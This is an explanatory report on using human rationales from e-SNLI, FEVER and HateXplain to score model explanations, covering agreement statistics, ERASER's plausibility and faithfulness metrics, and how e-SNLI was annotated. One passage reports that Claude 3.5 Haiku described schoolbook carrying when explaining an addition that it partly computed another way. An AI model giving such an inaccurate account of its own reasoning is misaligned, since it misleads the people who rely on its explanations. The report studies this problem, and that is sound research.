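# Human rationales as a standard for judging explanations: e-SNLI, FEVER and hate-speech highlights compared

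## What a human rationale is, and what it means to use one as a standard

Many language-processing systems learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled, such as film reviews marked as positive or social media posts marked as hateful. A human rationale is the reason a person gives for a label, in the form of a written explanation, some sentences of evidence, or a few highlighted words. Researchers collect rationales for several purposes, one of which is to compare them with a model's explanations. If a model labels a post as hateful, and some method identifies the words that influenced the label, a researcher can check whether people marked the same words.

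Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes agreement with human highlights as a common stand-in for how convincing an explanation is. But what counts as a human rationale differs considerably across three English-language datasets, e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain.

### Three tasks and the reasons people give

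e-SNLI covers natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open; the label for the open case is "neutral". Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, took an existing collection of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs and had crowdworkers explain the labels. In one pair, the premise has an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis has an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the worker's reason is that holding a stick means using one's hands. This is a free-text explanation, a reason in the annotator's own words. The workers also highlighted the words they considered essential, so e-SNLI has two forms of rationale for the same item.

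*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents 185,445 claims to be checked against Wikipedia. Annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information, and for the first two labels they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. For instance, a sentence identifying Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. Other claims need two sentences from different pages. Supporting the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank. A minimal group of sentences that together support or refute a claim is called an evidence set, and one claim can have several.

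In HateXplain, a dataset that Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built from Twitter and Gab posts, the task is to label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The real examples are full of slurs, so here is an invented one: "People from Eastbridge are vermin, run them out of town." An annotator might label this hateful and highlight "vermin" and "run them out". The dataset gives reasons only as highlighted words, and normal posts have no highlights.

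These forms carry different amounts of information. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) count evidence sentences as a kind of highlight, since both select part of the input. Free text can also state facts that the input leaves out. In one of their examples, from e-SNLI, a race dog runs on a track in the premise and around a yard in the hypothesis, and the written reason is that people don't usually have a race track in their yard. No selection of words from the two sentences states that fact, so a highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but the reader has to infer how they conflict.

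Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that evidence on its own does not explain anything, because it does not show how it leads to the label. Tan's example is a FEVER claim about the year the album *No Way Out* came out. One evidence sentence names the album, and the next gives a release date for "It". Marking both sentences shows where to look but leaves out the step that connects them, that "It" means the album, which Tan had to write out by hand. This argument seems right, and it means that a score based on evidence sentences or highlights can measure at most whether a model and a person selected the same text, not whether they drew the same inference from it.

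### From training aid to answer key

The idea of asking annotators for their reasons goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They wanted to train classifiers on less data, not to grade explanations. A classifier that learns from a long film review and the single word "positive" has to infer which words were responsible for the label, while an annotator who has just read the review already has some idea. The guidelines asked annotators to mark the passages in a positive review that would most encourage a reader to see the film, and those in a negative review that would most discourage one. Annotators were to mark enough to make a convincing case, but not to go out of their way to mark everything.

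Zaidan and colleagues then deleted a highlighted phrase from a review to make a second, weaker version. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to be less sure of the label on the weaker version than on the original. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The extra effort was moderate. For three of the four annotators they timed, labelling a review and marking the reasons took roughly twice as long as labelling alone.

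A rationale used to train a classifier can be incomplete and still useful, because the classifier also learns from the labels. This matters because the four annotators differed a lot in what they marked. The least thorough marked about 5 passages per review and the most thorough more than 11. Of the passages the least thorough annotator marked, 80% overlapped with something the most thorough had marked, but only 40% of the most thorough annotator's passages overlapped with something the least thorough had marked. In four cases, one annotator marked a passage as a reason for a positive label and another marked part of it as a reason for a negative one. One of these passages granted the film "its numerous flaws" and then said that it all comes together, so both readings are understandable.

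Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish three uses of human explanations. Researchers use them as extra training data for the task itself, as in the 2007 work; to train models that produce their own explanations; and as ground truth for evaluating a model's explanations. This report is about the third use, for which rationales must meet a much higher standard. Incomplete rationales slightly reduce a classifier's accuracy when used as training data, but when used as ground truth they cause good explanations to be marked wrong.

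### Plausible or faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Agreement with human rationales measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and only indirectly. Researchers can also ask people directly what they think of an explanation, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out, and people may be convinced by words that no annotator marked.

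An explanation can have one property without the other. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, on the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, a model can get 67% of the labels right from the hypothesis alone, without seeing the premise, because certain words give the label away. For example, "sleeping" appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise. Given the premise "A man plays guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", a model that has learned this shortcut could answer "contradiction" only because of the word "sleeping". A second component attached to the model, trained on human highlights to predict which words people tend to mark, could then mark both "plays guitar" and "sleeping".

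A human annotator would very likely mark the same words, so the explanation gets a perfect score for agreement. But it is false, because the premise played no part in the prediction. The model would have given the same answer if the premise had been "A man snores in bed". An accurate explanation of this model would highlight only "sleeping", and it would score lower against the human reference because it leaves out half of what the annotator marked.

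The example is made up, but Jacovi and Goldberg make the general point that when an explainer learns from human explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts a real case in which researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, as it added 36 and 59. Some of its features calculated, while others worked like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, as taught in school, and left out the lookup table. Anyone grading that reply against a person's account of the same sum would have found little to object to.

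Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of explanations should play no role in testing faithfulness, because people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful. If they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since it gives the judge no reason for suspicion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly cites studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its prediction was wrong.

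Plausibility still matters, because an explanation that nobody can understand is no use to a reader, however faithful it is. But plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that brings several rationale datasets together, scores them separately.

### How much people agree with each other

Human rationales are not much good as a standard if a different annotator would have given different ones, so it makes sense to check first how far annotators agree. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two annotators made the same choice, but for highlights it can be badly misleading.

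Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, shows why with a task in which about 1% of the words in a text are of the kind that annotators should mark. Suppose two annotators each mark 1% of the words and do not have a single word in common. They still agree on 98% of the text, because both left nearly all of it unmarked. Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by asking how much of the possible agreement *beyond chance* the annotators achieved:

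coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that would result if the annotators marked words at the same overall rates but chose them at random. Two people who each mark 1% of words at random would agree on 98.02% of them (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01). The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the observed 98% is slightly below the expected figure, so the coefficient is about −0.01, which is a much better description of two people who marked none of the same words.

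Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a less extreme case. Two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One chose "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. If each had chosen labels at random at these rates, both would say "statement" 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4) and both would say "request" 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), so the expected agreement is 54%. The coefficient is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means that 70% agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

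This calculation gives Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each of them uses each label. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It uses the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item, and estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead, and researchers can use it to treat some disagreements as worse than others. For example, confusing "hateful" with "normal" might count for more than confusing "hateful" with "offensive". Alpha can also be calculated when some judgements are missing. When all disagreements count the same, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are usually very close.

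Artstein reports that computational linguists have more or less settled on an agreement score of 0.8 as the mark of reliable annotation, with somewhat lower values acceptable in some circumstances. Thorne and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 for FEVER. Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain, which they note is much higher than for other hate-speech datasets. Both figures measure agreement on labels, so they don't show whether people who chose the same label would also point to the same reason.

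Even a high agreement coefficient would not show that the annotators are right because, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. This is a concern for hate speech. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite studies in which annotators often judged writing in African-American English to be disproportionately offensive. Annotators who shared that bias would agree closely with each other.

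### What to ask of each dataset

Ideally, the person who chose the label also gives the reason for it, as Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend. FEVER's annotators did both. The e-SNLI workers received the label along with the sentences, so they explained somebody else's decision, which they may not have shared. In HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues tried to get the original annotator to do the highlighting but did not always manage it. Even when the same person does both, the stated reason may be wrong. Tan cites psychological research, going back to Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, which found that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. This probably matters less for NLI, where others can check whether a stated reason justifies the label, than for a judgement that a post is offensive.

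Annotation guidelines differ on whether annotators must mark all the reasons for a label or only enough to support it. Under the 2007 film-review guidelines, annotators only had to mark enough. Tan contrasts these with a later sentiment dataset, whose annotators had to highlight *all* the words that reflect the sentiment. FEVER also required only enough, since its annotators judged whether the selected sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe" that the claim was true. The difference matters a great deal for scoring. If a review contains "great" twice and the annotator marks it once, a model that highlights both loses points for the one the annotator left unmarked.

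The datasets differ in how many reference rationales they give for each item. This matters because a label often has more than one good reason, and a model that finds a different reason from the annotator's gets no credit if the dataset records only one. e-SNLI has one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. HateXplain has highlights from two or three people for each hateful or offensive post. In FEVER, the number of evidence sets varies from claim to claim, depending on how much relevant evidence Wikipedia contains and how much of it the annotators found.

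## How agreement with human highlights is scored: the ERASER benchmark

For more than a decade after the 2007 film-review study, researchers who collected rationales mostly worked on separate datasets and scored models in their own ways, so their methods were hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER to fix this. They converted seven existing English datasets to one format: a text, a label, and the parts of the text that people marked as the reason for the label. They also proposed measures for scoring models against the marked text.

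Besides e-SNLI and FEVER, the benchmark includes film reviews, two sets of questions about passages of text, a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions (CoS-E), and reports of clinical trials. Average text length ranges from 16 words in e-SNLI to 4,761 in the trial reports. ERASER uses e-SNLI's highlights but not its written explanations, because the benchmark's measures only work when the reason is part of the input. It keeps only the FEVER claims that are supported or refuted by evidence in a single document.

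### Token F1 and IOU F1

Suppose a person highlights words 6 to 10 of a sentence and a model selects words 8 to 12. They have three words in common. Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's words that the model found. Here both are 3/5. Token F1 is their harmonic mean:

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

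The token F1 here is 0.6. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low unless both are fairly high, so a model can't get a good score by selecting everything. If the sentence has 20 words and the model selects them all, recall is perfect but precision is only 5/20, and token F1 is 0.4.

IOU F1 scores whole spans instead of individual words. IOU, or "intersection over union", is a measure from computer vision. Here it is the number of words in both spans divided by the number in at least one. DeYoung and colleagues considered an exact-match requirement too harsh, since one extra word rarely changes the meaning, so they count a predicted span as correct if its IOU with a human span is above 0.5. In the example, three words are in both spans and seven are in at least one, so the IOU is 3/7, or 0.43, and the span counts as a miss.

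If the model's selection moves one word to the left, to words 7 to 11, four words are in both spans and six are in at least one. The IOU is then 4/6, or 0.67, which counts as a full match. If this is the only span in the text, IOU F1 rises from 0 to 1, while token F1 rises only from 0.6 to 0.8.

For a single pair of spans, IOU F1 is token F1 converted to a pass or a fail. Token F1 equals 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), so the IOU threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.67, and anything above that passes. The two measures diverge when a text has several spans, because IOU F1 gives a one-word span as much weight as a ten-word span.

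The threshold is also much stricter for short spans. In e-SNLI, the average highlighted span is less than two words long. If a person marks "sleeping" and the model marks "is sleeping", the IOU is exactly 0.5, and the model gets no credit because the score must be above 0.5. A typical span in FEVER is about 30 words, and a model could leave out 12 of those words and still get full credit.

### AUPRC

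Many explanation methods give every word a score for how much it mattered, so someone has to choose the score above which a word counts as selected. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids that choice. Precision and recall are calculated for the top-scoring word alone, then for the top two, and so on through the text. Plotting precision against recall gives the curve.

If a person highlights three words in a ten-word text and a method ranks those words first, third and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first highlighted word, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. A common way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve is to average these figures, which gives 0.81. A method that ranked the three words at the top would score 1.

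A method that ranks words at random still scores above 0. In a long text, its AUPRC is roughly the share of words that people highlighted, so if they highlighted 300 words out of 1,000, it averages about 0.30. It averages higher in short texts, because a highlighted word often lands near the top by luck. With three highlighted words out of ten, the same share, the average over all possible orderings is 0.45. An AUPRC of 0.45 could therefore be well above chance on one dataset and no better than chance on another.

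### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC all compare the model's explanation with a person's, so they measure plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues instead change the input and observe what happens to the model's confidence. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label when it sees the whole input x, and let r be the words in the explanation. Then:

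comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

If the model relied on the words in r, its confidence should fall when they are missing, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. If those words are enough for the prediction, its confidence should barely change when it sees only them, so a low sufficiency score is good, even though the name suggests the opposite. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident when the words in r were removed.

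The made-up model from earlier answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping", regardless of the premise. Suppose its confidence in that answer is 0.95 with the word and 0.35 without it. The explanation "sleeping" gets a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0, which are both good scores. The explanation "plays guitar" gets 0 and 0.60, which are both rightly poor. But an explanation with both "plays guitar" and "sleeping" gets the same scores as "sleeping" alone, although the model never used "plays guitar".

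So these measures penalise an explanation for omitting a word that the model used, but not for adding words that it ignored. An explanation consisting of the entire input always has a sufficiency of 0. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of similar length.

When a method scores every word, ERASER sets the explanation's length in two ways. The first takes as many top-scoring words as people highlighted on average in that dataset, so the human rationales still influence the faithfulness score. The second repeats the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results. In texts as short as e-SNLI's, the top 1% is less than one word, so part of that average comes from explanations with almost nothing in them.

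### Scores on FEVER and e-SNLI

DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier for each dataset and then scored each input word in four ways. The first used the classifier's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes when the network combines them. The second used gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's numerical representation changed slightly. The third used LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each word matters. The fourth assigned random scores as a baseline. The table gives the results for FEVER and e-SNLI, using the averaged versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

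| Dataset | Word scores from | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| FEVER | Attention | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| FEVER | Gradients | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| FEVER | LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
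| e-SNLI | Gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |

Random scores agree with human highlights much better on e-SNLI than on FEVER, as one would expect, since people marked about 27% of the text in e-SNLI and 20% in FEVER, and e-SNLI's texts are far shorter. Raw scores on the two datasets therefore can't be compared. LIME on FEVER beats random scores by 0.047 and attention on e-SNLI beats them by only 0.038, even though LIME's raw score is much lower (0.291 against 0.395). On FEVER, attention agrees with people slightly less than random scores do.

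DeYoung and colleagues conclude that attention agrees better with human rationales than gradients or LIME do, but is less faithful. Attention does have a higher AUPRC than the other two methods on five datasets, but on FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME has the best score on all three measures. Plausibility and faithfulness diverge more clearly on the commonsense questions in CoS-E, where the words that mattered to the model were apparently not the ones people had highlighted. LIME agrees with people less than random scores do there (0.544 against 0.594), yet its comprehensiveness is three times that of random scores (0.223 against 0.072) and its sufficiency is also better.

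LIME may have an advantage on the two faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because it and they both test words by altering the input and observing the prediction. This overlap makes LIME's scores less surprising but doesn't make them wrong.

The two faithfulness measures can also rank explanations differently. On e-SNLI, attention does better than random scores on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that for some models and inputs, the two measures rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that a researcher who picks one of these measures is therefore making a substantive choice about what counts as faithful, and needs to justify it.

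ERASER also includes models that first select some words and then predict the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat these models as faithful by construction if the selecting and predicting parts are independent, and score them only on agreement with people. One such model had a token F1 of 0.379 on e-SNLI when it learned from labels alone, and 0.692 when it also learned from human highlights. Its F1 score for predicting labels hardly changed (0.903 and 0.917). The model could evidently predict labels about equally well from quite different selections of words, so a low agreement score is weak evidence that its selection was poor.

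### How reliable the agreement figures are

All of these scores depend on the human reference being reasonably stable. DeYoung and colleagues report "substantial or better" agreement between annotators for every dataset except the clinical-trial reports, which they did not check. Cohen's kappa for the rationales, rather than the labels, ranges from 0.618 to 0.854. FEVER has the highest and e-SNLI's is 0.743, but both figures are weaker evidence of stability than they look.

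The FEVER kappa is based on only 24 documents. Members of the benchmark's team annotated them and compared the results with the existing evidence. They had thought hard about what a rationale should be, so two ordinary annotators might not agree as closely. Kappa also varied between documents, with a reported spread of about 0.2 around the average, so a different 24 could easily have given a figure several hundredths higher or lower.

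The e-SNLI figure comes from a much larger sample, 9,807 items with three annotators each, but it compares each annotator with the majority of the three. This inflates agreement because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Suppose two annotators mark a word and the third does not. Comparing the annotators in pairs gives two disagreements out of three, while comparing each with the majority gives one. When all three make the same choice, both methods give zero, so comparison with the majority always gives exactly half as much disagreement as comparison in pairs.

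Comparing annotators with a majority that includes their own votes raises kappa substantially. If three people each marked a quarter of the words at random, their kappa with one another would be about 0, but their kappa with their own majority would be about 0.43. If chance agreement is similar under both methods, e-SNLI's kappa of 0.743 with the majority implies a kappa of roughly 0.5 between two individual annotators. This rough estimate is probably a better guide than 0.743 to how well one person's highlights predict another's, and it is well below the 0.8 that computational linguists usually want.

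### Incomplete references

DeYoung and colleagues write that their reference rationales are generally sufficient to justify the label but do not necessarily include all the evidence for it. For some datasets, they paid people to mark everything relevant in a sample of texts. In the film reviews, the original annotators had marked about 7% of the text in the validation set, and the new annotators marked 19%.

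If a model selects exactly that 19% and the original highlights all lie within it, its recall is perfect. But only about 39% of the words it selects are in the original reference, so its token F1 is about 0.56.

The benchmark lists the rationales in FEVER and e-SNLI as already "more or less" exhaustive, so nobody collected new annotations for them. That description is doubtful for FEVER, because its annotators only had to find enough evidence to justify the label.

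ERASER's measures are provisional. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that theirs are the best available, and describe measuring faithfulness as an open question. They write that "we do not privilege any one metric", and prefer to call their leaderboard a "results board". They released the answers to the test sets, partly because they didn't think the right way of scoring was settled.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

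The measures have nevertheless become standard. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing explanation methods, measures plausibility with token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC, and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) presents ERASER's agreement scores as a way to measure it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that research on explainable hate-speech detection commonly follows ERASER. The faithfulness measures have spread further because they need no human highlights. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to large language models with some attention layers removed. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check whether the values a language model cites from a child's medical record influence its prediction.

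But papers often use the same names for different calculations. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) keeps ERASER's 0.5 threshold for IOU F1. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses no threshold and instead averages the best overlap for each span. Muscato and colleagues describe the threshold in their main text, but the formula in their appendix is 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), which equals token F1 for a single item.

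Papers disagree about whether a high or low sufficiency score is good. Palacios and colleagues report a sufficiency of 0.95 as evidence that the cited values alone reproduce the prediction. Under ERASER's definition, 0.95 would mean that the model lost nearly all its confidence when given only those values. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) also treats high sufficiency as good, but it counts changes of label instead of changes in confidence. If removing the explanation cuts a model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.55 without changing its answer, comprehensiveness is 0.44 under ERASER's definition and 0 under theirs.

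The direction of the sufficiency scale is easy to get wrong. Under ERASER's convention, lower sufficiency scores are better, so a negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency means that models that do better on one tend to do better on the other. Muscato and colleagues use this convention and find a correlation of −0.52 across the models they tested on HateXplain, but they interpret it as a trade-off. In the same comparison, IOU F1 and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.01, although both are supposed to measure plausibility. This suggests that a model's rank for plausibility can depend heavily on the choice of measure. It doesn't prove that the two measures are unrelated in general, because there were only about ten models and the AUPRC scores used graded highlights instead of a yes or no for each word.

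*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* adds token F1, IOU F1 and comprehensiveness, subtracts sufficiency, and reports the result as overall performance. Merging the scores seems unwise, because the total can rise when a model's explanations match human highlights more closely but become less faithful.

Banerjee and colleagues, who tested two language models on e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain, interpret overlap more carefully. They call token F1 "span agreement" because it measures shared words, not how convincing an explanation is. In one FEVER example, the claim is that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. The human rationale includes a statement that Egypt is in North Africa, while the model cites only the words that name Cairo as the capital. The model's span agreement is only 0.33, but its prediction changes when those words are removed, and most readers would probably consider its shorter explanation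 better.

They also asked people to rate how convincing the models' explanations were, and the ratings correlated with span agreement at 0.67. This is some of the more direct evidence that overlap tracks plausibility, but the raters saw the models' written explanations, not the spans that token F1 scored. Good written explanations may simply tend to come with well-chosen spans.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that deletion-based measures, such as ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency, do not suit explanations in natural language. An explanation such as "people don't usually have a race track in their yard" contains words that are not in the input, so a researcher cannot delete those words from the input and see whether the prediction changes.

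## How the e-SNLI explanations and highlights were collected

The sentence pairs in e-SNLI come from the older Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose premises are photo captions. SNLI's crowdworkers read a caption and wrote three hypotheses: one the caption entails, one it contradicts and one it neither entails nor contradicts. Camburu and colleagues then had other crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk explain the labels.

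### Highlighting first, then writing

Camburu and colleagues showed each worker the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label, and asked why the pair had that label. The worker first highlighted the words that seemed essential, then wrote an explanation using them. At least half of the highlighted words had to appear in the explanation with the same spelling, since requiring all of them might have led to ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to contain some words the worker had not highlighted, because a correct explanation has to connect the key words, not just list them.

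Automatic checks in the browser blocked explanations of fewer than three words and exact copies of the premise or hypothesis. Workers were trusted to follow other instructions. They were told to focus on what was not obvious and skip anything that appeared in both sentences. They were also told to write explanations that made sense on their own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women".

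The highlights were mainly meant to keep the written explanations on topic. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), mentions as an additional benefit that the highlights could be used to train or evaluate models. Many later papers nevertheless score models against the highlights alone.

The 6,325 workers wrote 86 explanations each on average, but the standard deviation was 403, so a few people must have written a very large share. These figures imply that a randomly chosen explanation came from a worker who wrote, on average, nearly 2,000 ((86² + 403²) / 86). Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that when a dataset has few annotators, models can learn the habits of individuals. This applies to e-SNLI despite its many workers, because a few of them wrote so much of it. Their paper gives e-SNLI's average as 860 explanations per worker, which must be a misprint, since the total would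 then be over five million.

Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an explanation may be little more than a guess when the worker doubts the label. They suggest asking workers whether they agree with the label. Camburu and colleagues don't describe any such check.

### Different rules for each label

What a worker could highlight, and how much the explanation had to cover, depended on the label.

| Label | Highlighting | Written explanation |
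|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise; words in the hypothesis encouraged but optional | Must justify every part of the hypothesis that is not in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence | One conflict is enough |
| Neutral | At least one word in the hypothesis; none allowed in the premise | One unsupported detail is enough |

The ban on highlighting premise words for neutral pairs was meant to prevent a common mistake. A pair is neutral because the hypothesis adds something that the premise does not settle. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, workers easily got this backwards and looked for premise details missing from the hypothesis. Contradictions did not cause this confusion because they usually hold in both directions, and people naturally state entailments in the right direction ("A dog is an animal").

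The rules can almost completely determine which words a worker highlights. In one neutral pair, the premise is "Two doctors perform surgery on patient" and the hypothesis is "Two doctors are performing surgery on a man". *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) quotes a worker's explanation: "Not every patient is a man." This is a good reason, and it depends on both "patient" and "man". But the worker could not highlight "patient", which is in the premise, and was supposed to skip the words about the doctors and the surgery, which are in both sentences, so only "man" was left. Anyone who followed the instructions would have highlighted much the same words, whatever they thought the reason was.

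Suppose the reference highlight is "man". A model that marks "patient" and "man" has chosen exactly the words that the written explanation compares, but half of its selection counts as wrong and its token F1 is 0.67. A model that marks only "man" scores 1. If the hypothesis were "Two doctors are having lunch", the label would be contradiction, and the worker would also have to highlight something in the premise, probably "surgery". The neutral label depends on the premise just as much, but its highlight can't include words from the premise.

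Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) say in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* that the instruction to skip repeated words also makes some highlights unconvincing. In an entailment pair from their paper, the premise describes two children lying on a rug with some wooden bricks between them, and the hypothesis describes two children on a rug. Nearly every word of the hypothesis is also in the premise, so a worker who followed the instruction strictly would have little to highlight except the word for lying down. Yet most people would say that the hypothesis is true because of the children and the rug.

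### How much of each pair the highlights cover

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that highlights cover close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral pairs. The average across the dataset is 25.2%, and SNLI has about the same number of pairs for each label, so the figure for contradictions must be around 20%.

Carton and colleagues describe neutral pairs as a case of evidence through absence, where the pair is neutral because of something the premise lacks, and nobody can highlight a missing word. This partly explains why neutral pairs have lower highlight coverage than entailment pairs, but the rule against highlighting premise words in neutral pairs probably matters more. *LiTEx* (2025) reports an average of 13.81 words in the premise and 7.41 in the hypothesis for a sample of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, so the hypothesis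 is only about 35% of a typical pair. Even if workers had highlighted every word they were allowed to, neutral pairs would still have had lower coverage than entailment pairs actually have. Workers highlighted nearly half of the hypothesis words in neutral pairs.

A model can score much higher just by learning this rule. Given these averages, a model that marks every word in a neutral pair gets a token F1 of about 0.28, while one that marks the whole hypothesis and nothing in the premise gets about 0.63 without judging which words matter. Some of the gain in token F1 that DeYoung and colleagues got by training a model on e-SNLI's highlights may have come from learning where workers were allowed to highlight.

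Workers could not highlight the premise in neutral pairs, and the effects of this rule can also be mistaken for facts about human reasoning. *LiTEx* sorts e-SNLI's explanations into eight kinds of reasoning and finds that highlight length varies with the kind. When an explanation points out that the premise doesn't mention something, the worker has usually highlighted very little in the premise, but most such explanations belong to neutral pairs.

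Researchers disagree about whether the highlights are comprehensive, meaning that they include all the relevant words. Carton and colleagues expect them to be, because the texts are short and, as they understand it, the workers had instructions to mark everything relevant. Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree, citing the ban on premise words and the fact that one piece of evidence was enough for neutral and contradictory pairs. The protocol supports Wiegreffe and Marasović. For example, one premise describes a laughing child in a swing and a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The worker wrote that a child need not be a daughter and that a woman need not be a mother. Either point would have been enough, and the worker left out a third, that standing behind a swing is not necessarily playing.

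Wiegreffe and Marasović go further and argue that highlighting cannot justify a neutral label. In their example, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the highlighted words amount to "man running on the sidewalk". Those words alone don't show that the pair is neutral, because the label depends on the premise not mentioning running. They recommend against using highlights like these to evaluate models. This seems right, and the problem affects about a third of e-SNLI.

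Workers can highlight the same words for different reasons, even where the rules leave them free to choose what to highlight. In one *LiTEx* example, two workers both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other wrote that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Of the 1,002 pairs, 61.2% had explanations that used more than one kind of reasoning, although everyone was explaining the same label. The share was highest for entailment pairs (78%) and lowest for neutral pairs (48%). Each test pair has three explanations, which capture some of this variety, but each training pair has only one.

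### Templates and errors

Some workers saved time by joining the two sentences with a stock phrase. They wrote "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs and "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailments, which restates the label without giving a reason for it. Camburu and colleagues listed such templates, 56 by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count, and searched the dataset for explanations that differed from one of them by fewer than 10 characters. They found that 11% of the explanations, more than 60,000, met this criterion, and collected new ones for those pairs.

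Some uninformative explanations remained in the dataset. *NILE* (2020), a paper on models that explain their NLI predictions, removes every training pair whose explanation contains the entire premise or hypothesis. This reduces the training set by roughly 3%, from about 549,000 pairs to about 532,000.

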